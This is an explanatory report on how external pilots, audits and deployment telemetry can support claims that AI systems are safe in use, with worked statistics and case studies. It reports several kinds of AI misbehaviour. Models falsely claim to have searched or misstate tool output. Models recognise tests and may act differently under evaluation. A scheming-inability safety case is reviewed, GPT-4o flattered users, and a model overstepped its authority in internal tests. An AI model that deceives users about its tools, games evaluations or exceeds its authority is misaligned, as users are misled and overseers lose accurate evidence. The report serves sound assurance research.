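# External pilots, adversarial review and deployment telemetry as evidence that AI systems are safe in use

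## What it means to claim that an AI system is safe in use

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and, in many products, also searches the web, runs code or edits files. At release, its developer usually publishes a system card describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. People who buy, insure or regulate the product have a more practical question, which is how often it will do harm once people use it. A direct answer is a production safety claim, a statement that a named system, used in a named setting, causes a named harm no more often than a stated bound. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, acknowledges that most tests before release give limited evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use.

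### The model, the system and the test score

The model is the trained network at the core of the product, which takes in text and produces text. People use the deployed system, which includes the model, the operator's standing instructions to it, the tools it can call, safeguards such as filters and monitors, and the users themselves, whose requests and habits determine which weaknesses show. Suppose an assistant tells a user that it has searched the web when it has not. The model produced the sentence, but an instruction always to cite sources may have made the false claim more likely, and the search tool may have been down. A list of tool calls on the user's screen would have shown that the claim was false.

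*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) concludes that nobody can assess safety apart from the surrounding system and its use. It adds that companies building on another firm's model face a further difficulty, because they cannot control whether the supplier updates the model after the safety assessment.

Engineers of older technologies already assess safety in a particular context of use. The US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and it considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the hazards lie in the environment, so safety cannot be discussed without specifying the environment. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory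 but worse in the home of a person who needs assistance. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call safety in a context of use "downstream" and contrast it with the "upstream" work that dominates research on large language models, such as testing whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

Researchers disagree about how far safety depends on the system and its setting rather than on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. In a more moderate reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket rules either way do not help. Both positions can be right, because O'Keefe is writing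 about where to intervene. A developer may well fix false reports of tool use by retraining the model, but whether the fix worked is still a question about the system.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) distinguishes reliability, which a component such as a model can have by itself, from safety, which it cannot. A model can be reliable and still cause harm if a malicious user is directing it. An unreliable model may cause no harm if the people and procedures around it stop its errors from becoming hazards.

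A test score is even further removed from a claim about use. OpenAI tests its new models on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, gave unsafe answers to 21.0% of the harassment prompts. In a sample of live ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies, a rate about 330 times lower. For extremist content, the test found no unsafe answers, but the rate in live traffic was 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The tests were not faulty; their prompts were deliberately hard. Their scores measure how a model behaves under pressure, and reading them as the rate of harm among ordinary users can overestimate or underestimate that rate.

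### The parts of a claim

In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a notation for setting out safety arguments, a claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. "Our model is safe" fails that condition because, whatever goes wrong, the developer can reply that it meant a different kind of harm, that the harm happened in a customer's product, or that it was too rare to count. A claim can also be verifiably true but tell an outsider very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that says it thought about safety before deploying a system.

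A checkable claim names the system version, the setting and users, the harm, the bound, the period, and the degree of confidence. Here is one for an imaginary assistant:

> During the first three months after general release, at most 10 of every 100,000 replies from version 1 of the assistant in its public chat product falsely state that the assistant has run a search or another tool. The developer is 95% confident of this.

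Published figures on real systems show why a safety claim has to specify both the model version and the setting. Williams and colleagues track a category named "Lying About Tools", in which the model misstates a tool's output or invents a result that it attributes to a tool. They measured 65.0 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 206.8 for its successor GPT-5.4, so a claim about "ChatGPT" that named no version would have covered two rates that differ by a factor of about three. Their sample also leaves out business customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, and every conversation with an attached file, so it can't be used to estimate how often the same model misreports its tools to an accountant who has uploaded a spreadsheet.

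Whether the claim holds can depend on how the harm is defined. The category "Lying About Tools" is broader than the imaginary claim, since it includes misreporting a search that did take place. A separate category covers a model that uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched, which GPT-5.4 did in 35.2 of 100,000 replies. If that counts as falsely telling the user that it ran a search, this behaviour alone would put GPT-5.4 over a bound of 10 per 100,000. If the claim requires an explicit false sentence, these figures do not show whether the model stayed within the bound.

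How strict the bound is depends on which replies are counted. If only one reply in twenty has anything to do with a tool, a bound of ten falsehoods in 100,000 replies permits one in every 500 replies where a falsehood of this kind could arise. A rate also doesn't limit the total, so an assistant that gives 100 million replies in three months could mislead users 10,000 times and stay within its bound. A test cannot establish whether that is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the question of whether a risk is tolerable as a social and political one that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits, and they warn that minor risks may become intolerable at vast scale.

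A misbehaviour rate measured in the first fortnight may not hold for the quarter. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the standing instructions during those weeks complicate the comparison. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach explicit conditions to every finding, and to withdraw the finding once a condition no longer holds.

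Developers most easily leave confidence out of a safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for two separate judgments, how safe the system is and how sure the assessor is of that assessment. An engineer might put the chance of a critical failure in an aircraft below one in a billion per hour and be 95% confident of the figure, which means expecting one such judgment in twenty to be wrong. A developer can have little confidence in a strict bound, and a reader who sees only the bound cannot tell how confident the developer is.

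Claims about catastrophe need the same parts, but those parts are much harder to supply. Google DeepMind has published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed that argument externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They thought it was unusually explicit for the field, but still found most of the parts missing.

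| Part | False tool use (imaginary) | Severe harm by scheming (as Barrett and colleagues found it) |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 1 with its instructions, tools and safeguards | Gemini 2.5 Pro; unclear whether tools, memory and guardrails are included |
| Setting and users | The public, in the chat product | "Internal deployment"; no detail on which teams or purposes, in a company of about 185,000 people |
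| Harm | A false statement that a search or tool ran | "Severe harm", with no definition |
| Bound | 10 in 100,000 replies | No rate; the claim is one of inability |
| Period | Three months from release | No account of what would make the claim lapse |
| Confidence | 95% | None given |

The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves before they could begin. They defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

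The larger difference is in how the two claims can be checked. The first can hold despite some failures, so an investigator can test it by counting them. For a claim about mass casualties, no number of failures is acceptable, and the events are too rare to count anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million conversations has less than a one in ten chance of containing one. Anyone defending such a claim therefore has to argue from what the model cannot do or what the safeguards would stop.

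### Kinds of evidence

Two of the terms in this field refer to documents. A system card is mainly descriptive. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and its reader can ask at each step whether the conclusion follows. Either document is only as good as the evidence in it, which comes from several kinds of work:

- Internal validation: tests and sign-off documents that the developer designs, runs and reports itself. Did the system pass the checks that its maker chose?
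- Trial deployment: limited real use by outside people or organisations before general release. What goes wrong when people bring their own work to the system?
- Adversarial review: examination by people whose task is to find reasons why the safety claim fails, which safety engineers call defeaters. Does the claim survive someone who wants to refute it?
- Audit: an independent party's check of the developer's claims against evidence, including evidence that is not public. Are the developer's statements true?
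- Pilot assessment: a first, limited run of an outside audit procedure. Can outsiders carry out this kind of check at all?
- Deployment telemetry: records of a released system's behaviour and use, such as logs, automatic flags, user reports and incident reports. How often does the failure occur in use?

The categories overlap. In deployment simulation, a developer gives an unreleased model real past conversations to continue. This is internal validation when the developer runs it alone, but the conversations are telemetry from an earlier model.

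Writers use the word "pilot" for two different things. One is a trial deployment, which tests the AI system itself, as when a hospital lets fifty doctors use an assistant for a month before the general release. The other is a pilot assessment, which mainly tests an audit method. Brundage and colleagues mean this second kind when they call for early pilots of the most demanding forms of audit. A pilot assessment can succeed completely, with good access and a workable procedure, without establishing whether the system is safe. A developer that reports "a successful external pilot" should say which kind it ran.

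### How much a piece of evidence counts

Suppose the developer of the imaginary assistant has a signed statement that a committee reviewed the assistant's honesty about its tools and approved the release. The company produces such a statement for every product it releases, so this one would exist whether the claim of 10 in 100,000 were true or the real rate were 200 in 100,000. The statement is therefore no reason to believe the claim.

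The likelihood ratio puts this into numbers:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

A reader updates a belief by multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio. The committee's statement has a ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the odds.

Suppose a checker compares random replies from live use with the log of tool calls. For simplicity, assume the true rate of falsehoods is either 10 per 100,000 or 200 per 100,000, which is close to the figure for GPT-5.4's broader category. The checker reads 100 replies and finds no falsehoods. This would happen 99% of the time at the lower rate and 82% of the time at the higher one, a ratio of 1.2, so someone who started at even odds should now think the lower rate is 55% likely. If the checker instead found no falsehoods in 2,000 replies, the chances would be 82%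 and 1.8%, a ratio of about 45, and the same person should think the lower rate is 98% likely. The developer could report "no failures found" in both cases, but the second check is stronger evidence because an assistant with the higher rate would very probably have failed it.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the alternative rate being considered. The same 2,000 clean replies are only 1.2 times as likely if the true rate is 10 per 100,000 as they are if it is 20 per 100,000, and telling those two rates apart takes a far larger sample.

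Some evidence that looks like observation is nearly as weak as the committee's statement. An absence of user complaints is one example. A user who reads "I searched and found nothing" usually cannot tell whether a search took place, so complaints would be scarce at either rate. A test result that the developer picked for publication from a dozen others is also weak, because a good result was likely to turn up among the dozen whether or not the claim was true.

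Bloomfield and Rushby separate the measured claim ("a checker found no falsehood in 2,000 replies") from the useful claim that someone wants to draw from it ("the assistant stays within its bound for three months"), and they apply the ratio to the useful claim. Inferring the second claim from the first requires assuming that the checker recognises false reports, that the 2,000 replies resemble the rest, and that the assistant does not change in the meantime. Doubt about any of these assumptions moves the ratio closer to 1.

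Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to Google DeepMind's tests of stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing. They judged the results moderate support for the statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, and only weak support for the statement that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They published no numerical ratios, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Overlap matters whenever a developer presents many favourable results together, because two tests that rely on the same checker will both miss the problems that checker cannot detect. Multiplying their ratios as if the tests were independent counts part of the evidence twice.

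## Why a developer's own tests and documents are not enough

A developer may run dozens of tests before a release, but the same company writes and runs them and decides how to score them. One wrong assumption about how people will use the product can therefore affect every result. The case against relying on internal validation starts from this problem and does not assume that anyone is dishonest. It has five premises, each open to a serious objection.

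### Test inputs differ from real use

People who write test prompts have to guess what users will ask. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, praised the companies' testing teams but doubted that they include a fluent speaker of every language in which people use these systems. He estimated that about a billion people now have access to them, in at least tens of languages. He also wanted lawyers, doctors and other outsiders to report flaws, because finding some flaws takes knowledge that a testing team may lack.

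A developer often has records of real use and can test on those instead of guessing. Epic Systems, a software company whose customers include 56% of US hospitals and health systems, had such records. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

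Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the sepsis prediction model when Wong, Otles and colleagues published what they described as its first independent validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They reviewed the records of 27,697 adults admitted to Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays and developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays (7%).

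Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model had an AUC of 0.63. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6 or more, it raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Warnings are most useful before doctors act, and the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

Testing on real inputs had not been enough, partly because hospitals differ. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83 in outside tests of Epic's first model. Epic's figure was about right for some hospitals, but a hospital could not have known in advance whether it was one of them.

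### The developer chooses the tests, the thresholds and what to publish

Differences between hospitals do not fully explain the gap at Michigan. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practice varies. It dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one that federal health agencies use, and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

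Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had measured how well the model predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. A hospital that buys a warning system presumably wants to know about the cases its clinicians would otherwise miss.

Developers can also choose well, and the best argument for trusting them is the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022. It addressed the earlier criticisms and let each health system fine-tune the model on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, including Michigan's.

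| Version | Epic's own AUC | Michigan, 2018–19 | Four health systems, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, released in 2018 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2, released in 2022 | 0.83–0.86 | not tested | 0.82–0.92 |

The two outside studies defined sepsis differently, so the last column gives the fairest comparison between versions. Epic's range for the first version was far too high for Michigan, and its range for the second was about right. A hospital that had only Epic's figures could not have known this. It would have seen a modest improvement between versions.

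Even the accurate range leaves out much that a hospital needs to know. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. At Emory Healthcare the AUC was 0.90 when the researchers counted each encounter once and 0.76 when they counted every prediction made during it, so a developer could truthfully publish only the higher figure.

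AI developers have still more freedom, because they also decide which results should stop a release. Many have published safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps such as pausing development. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

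Those scores need some caution because the assessors used their own judgment to grade against a demanding ideal. They also scored written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. The assessors accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. The developers also knew the most about their systems, so it is hard to see who else could have set the first thresholds.

None of this helps an outsider who wants to know whether a company has kept its commitments, and vaguer commitments are harder to break. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

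The developer also decides what the public hears about the results. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a negative finding. Hiring outside testers does not automatically solve this, because developers can often influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments.

### A finished document can leave the hazard in place

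On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, most likely after overflowing during air-to-air refuelling. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod about eighteen months earlier.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case was supposed to identify, assess and reduce every hazard that could destroy the aircraft. Haddon-Cave called it a "lamentable job from start to finish". It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

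In the Review, he traces the fatal hazard through three organisations. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's project team the impression that the job was complete. The project team took over the remaining hazards and classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports.

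Haddon-Cave judged the whole process a paper exercise. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, so the people involved assumed it was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as a set of boxes to tick. Haddon-Cave (2017) added in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where fuel and hot pipes lay close together.

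He also found that audits of military safety cases generally looked at the process instead of the substance. A former railway inspector had made a similar complaint at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what was happening on the ground.

Haddon-Cave largely blamed this one bad document rather than safety cases in general. He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss, and he called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended keeping them but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that their writers would start from what could go wrong. Each aircraft type would have a single concise case, kept up to date throughout its life and backed by one register of risks. The people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major part in writing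 it. According to Haddon-Cave's statement of December 2009, the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent authority for military airworthiness.

He recommended that the regulator and the armed services write risk cases "in-house", taking the work away from industry. Applied to an AI assistant, that would mean a hospital writing its own risk case with the help of its nurses and doctors, instead of accepting the supplier's.

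A careless safety case can still be signed, so a reader who sees only the signature learns no more than one who sees only the committee's approval of the imaginary assistant. To learn anything about the hazard, the reader has to see what the testers tried, what they found and which problems remain open. QinetiQ's part in the affair also shows that an outsider's signature adds little unless the outsider has examined the work.

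### Models can recognise tests

Unlike an aircraft, a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. Nine leading models were asked to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC in that study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one.

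Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve models, several of them newer, and 746 transcripts (413 from tests and 333 from real use). They noticed that a question that brings out one model's awareness may work badly on another, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of twenty. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored best. The transcripts and questions differ from those of 2025, so the two sets of scores cannot be compared to measure how fast the ability is growing.

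The scores have other weaknesses. The real-use transcripts came from public collections, which probably do not match any company's actual traffic. Models also judged some transcripts partly by their style. Conversations produced by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that read them, whatever the users had asked for. Asking "is this a test?" may also make a model more suspicious. The AUC depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, so this does no harm if suspicion rises equally for test and real-use transcripts, but nobody has shown that it does.

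A more basic objection is that a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their measure as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. But there is some evidence that models do notice unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests. Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures exclude cases in which a model notices a test without saying so.

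Recognising a test also seems to affect a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on safety-related tasks by altering the internal signals that track whether it is being tested. A model may behave well because it detects a test, which would make a developer's results too favourable. It may also misbehave because it treats its actions in a test as having no consequences, which would make the results too harsh.

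This premise probably matters less for ordinary errors than for deliberate misconduct. An assistant that misreports a search because it has confused two tool outputs will presumably do the same in a test that it recognises. Developers can also make tests harder to spot by building them from real conversations, and OpenAI has compared how often its models take each kind for a test. But the developer of a model that scores close to 0.9 needs to argue that the model would have produced the same clean results if it had thought the users were real.

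### The system changes after sign-off

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change their habits. The Nimrod's safety record became misleading in the same way, though more slowly. The Review traces the fire to design decisions over two decades. The builders fitted the original hot duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added a further section in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The RAF then flew the aircraft much harder from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. Much of the 30-year record that had reassured everyone came from a time when the aircraft had different equipment and was flown less hard.

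A developer can retest after every change, faster and more cheaply than any outsider. An AI company can rerun thousands of automated tests overnight. This works well for changes that the developer makes itself, provided that it does retest and that the tests are informative.

Customers make changes too. Each of the four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study had fine-tuned Epic's model on its own past patients, so Wong, Currey and colleagues could not say how the model performs without fine-tuning. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the second version, more than 100 organisations were still using the first, so Epic's newest figures did not describe the version they were using. A business that builds on a language model may add instructions, documents and tools that the model's developer never sees.

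*MASSC Issue 3*, the British military airworthiness authority's manual on safety cases for aircraft, requires a safety case's main claim to specify the type of operation and the environment. According to the manual, a single claim that an aircraft is safe for all operations everywhere is unlikely to convince anyone. When the aircraft gets a new task, its operators can see that the old argument does not cover it, and they go back over the evidence. This works because a military commander knows when an aircraft starts a new task, but the supplier of a general-purpose assistant often does not know when a customer starts using it to check prescriptions.

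### What insiders are best placed to find

Internal validation still has value. Insiders can test a model months before anyone else sees it, switch off its safeguards, examine its training and repeat an experiment until they understand the result. Longpre says internal teams have a lot of expertise and deeper access than outsiders, and regards internal and external testing as complementary. After the criticism of Epic's sepsis model, only the company's own engineers could rebuild it.

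A developer's own findings are strongest when they go against its interest. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

An outsider has good reason to believe that result without seeing the tests. OpenAI stood to gain from the release and had every incentive to look for an innocent explanation, so it was far more likely to shelve the model if the model really had overstepped than if it had not. A company might get some credit for appearing careful, but giving up a planned release is a large sacrifice to make for that credit.

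The press reports on the decision do not show how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have overstepped in customers' use, or whether other faults went unnoticed. OpenAI's pre-release checks had not stopped the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. If the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra had found no faults, OpenAI's announcement of that result would have been much weaker evidence, because OpenAI would have announced the same result if the tests had missed the fault.

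Internal evidence is better at refuting a safety claim than at establishing one. If a developer claims that its model cannot do something, one sound demonstration to the contrary refutes the claim. Refuting a claim about a rate takes more work, because someone has to count failures in a large sample of ordinary conversations, but nobody is better placed to do that than the developer.

A clean result shows that a particular version of a system passed particular tests. To conclude from this that harm in use will stay below some limit, the developer has to make assumptions that more tests of the same kind cannot confirm. Someone has to check those assumptions against real use, or give people who did not design the tests enough access to challenge them.

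## How many observations a claimed failure rate needs

Suppose the developer of the imaginary assistant checks 5,000 random replies from live use against the log of tool calls and finds no false report of a search or other tool use. The safety claim was that at most 10 of every 100,000 replies contain such a report. At exactly that rate, 5,000 replies would contain 0.5 false reports on average, so finding none is unsurprising. There would still be a 22% chance of finding none if the true rate were three times as high.

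### The rule of three

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of replies. If replies fail independently of each other, the chance that one reply is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

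95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

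For the assistant, 5,000 clean replies support a bound of 60 per 100,000. A bound of 10 per 100,000 needs 3 ÷ 0.0001, or 30,000 clean replies. The 2,000 clean replies in the earlier example were enough to tell a rate of 10 per 100,000 from a rate of 200, but they support a bound no lower than 150.

A system that meets the claim can still fail this test. An assistant with a true rate of 5 failures per 100,000 replies, half the claimed limit, has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 replies. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the bound to 16 per 100,000, above the limit of 10. A developer who expects a true rate of 5 per 100,000 and wants an 80% chance of showing that it is below 10 needs about 195,000 replies, and the test then allows up to 12 failures.

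### The same calculation for self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety*, the classic statement of this problem, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
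|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

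Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic, partly because human driving keeps getting safer: the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. They concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that the cars cause few enough deaths, and that developers also need simulations, focused tests and pilot studies. Crashes are more common than deaths, so their rate can be measured over far fewer miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a later analysis of Waymo's driverless taxis that covered 7.14 million miles. At the human rate, one would expect 0.08 deaths over that distance.

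A popular assistant produces observations much faster than a fleet of cars. An assistant that gives 100 million replies in three months produces 30,000 in about 40 minutes. A person who spent a minute checking each of those 30,000 would need 500 hours, so developers usually have a language model do the checking. The grader, whether a person or a model, makes mistakes.

### Failures that the grader misses

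If the grader catches a share s of the failures, the chance that a given reply contains a failure and the grader flags it is p × s. A sample with no flags therefore puts a bound on that product, and the bound on the failure rate itself is:

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/(n × s)

A grader that catches 60% of false reports raises the requirement from 30,000 replies to 50,000. The developer also has to estimate s, the share the grader catches, usually by giving it some known failures. If the grader catches 18 out of 30, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 77%. At 40%, the developer needs 75,000 replies.

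Medical researchers face the same difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long, whenever a report gives zero events.

One company's automatic check missed most of the problems that human reviewers found. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares the check, which passes or fails test conversations, with a full human reading of the transcripts for an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two (22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%). These are kinds of problem, not individual failures, but if s were in that interval, supporting the assistant's bound would take between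 55,000 and 480,000 clean replies. In a second batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing and the reviewers confirmed 23 defects; if s is zero, no number of clean replies can support the bound.

The result was zero because the check failed a conversation only if the software crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also graded the conversations, and in a set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the check. The zero therefore doesn't show how well language models detect failures in general. A developer needs to measure s for the whole chain, from the reply to the number in the report, because even a good grader doesn't help if its findings never reach the report.

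### Replies from the same customers

The rule of three also depends on the replies being independent, and replies to the same business customer usually are not. If a business's instructions encourage the assistant to claim it has checked something, or if the search tool the business connected often fails, the assistant's replies to that business tend to fail together.

Survey statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. For customers, ρ is 0 if a failure in one reply says nothing about the same customer's other replies, and 1 if a customer's replies either all fail or all succeed. With m replies from each customer, the standard correction is:

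design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n ÷ design effect

Suppose the 30,000 clean replies come from 20 customers, 1,500 from each, and ρ is 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 1,499 × 0.01, or about 16, so the replies give only as much information as about 1,900 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 160 per 100,000 instead of 10. If the grader also misses 40% of failures, the bound rises to roughly 270 per 100,000, which is above the rate Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 in the broader category of lying about tools.

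At such a low failure rate, even a correlation of 0.01 means that failures are spread very unevenly across customers. It would arise, for example, if one customer in a hundred had a set-up in which 1% of replies were false and nobody else had any failures. The overall rate would be 10 per 100,000. A random group of 20 customers would have an 82% chance of including no one with the bad set-up, and reviewers would then find no failures however many replies they read.

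More customers help much more than more replies from the same ones. With ρ at 0.01, replies from 20 customers can never be worth more than 2,000 independent ones. To get the equivalent of 30,000, the developer could choose any of these:

| Replies per customer | Design effect | Replies needed | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 32,700 | 3,270 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 59,700 | 597 |
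| 1,500 | 15.99 | 479,700 | 320 |

This matters for trial deployments, which often involve a few organisations that use the product heavily. A sample with no failures also gives no estimate of ρ, so the developer has to estimate it from an earlier version or from a similar, more common failure.

If the sample contains failures, the analyst can, instead of using the formula, redraw whole customers at random thousands of times and see how much the failure rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, redrew 82 scientific papers in this way 10,000 times, keeping all the data from the same paper together. The method doesn't work on a sample with no failures, because every redraw also gives a failure rate of zero.

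### False alarms

A grader can also flag replies that are fine. Suppose it catches 90% of false reports and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good replies. If 10 of 100,000 replies are false reports, it flags 9 of them and about 100 of the 99,990 good replies. A developer who reported every flag as a failure would count about 109 failures instead of 10, overstating the rate about elevenfold.

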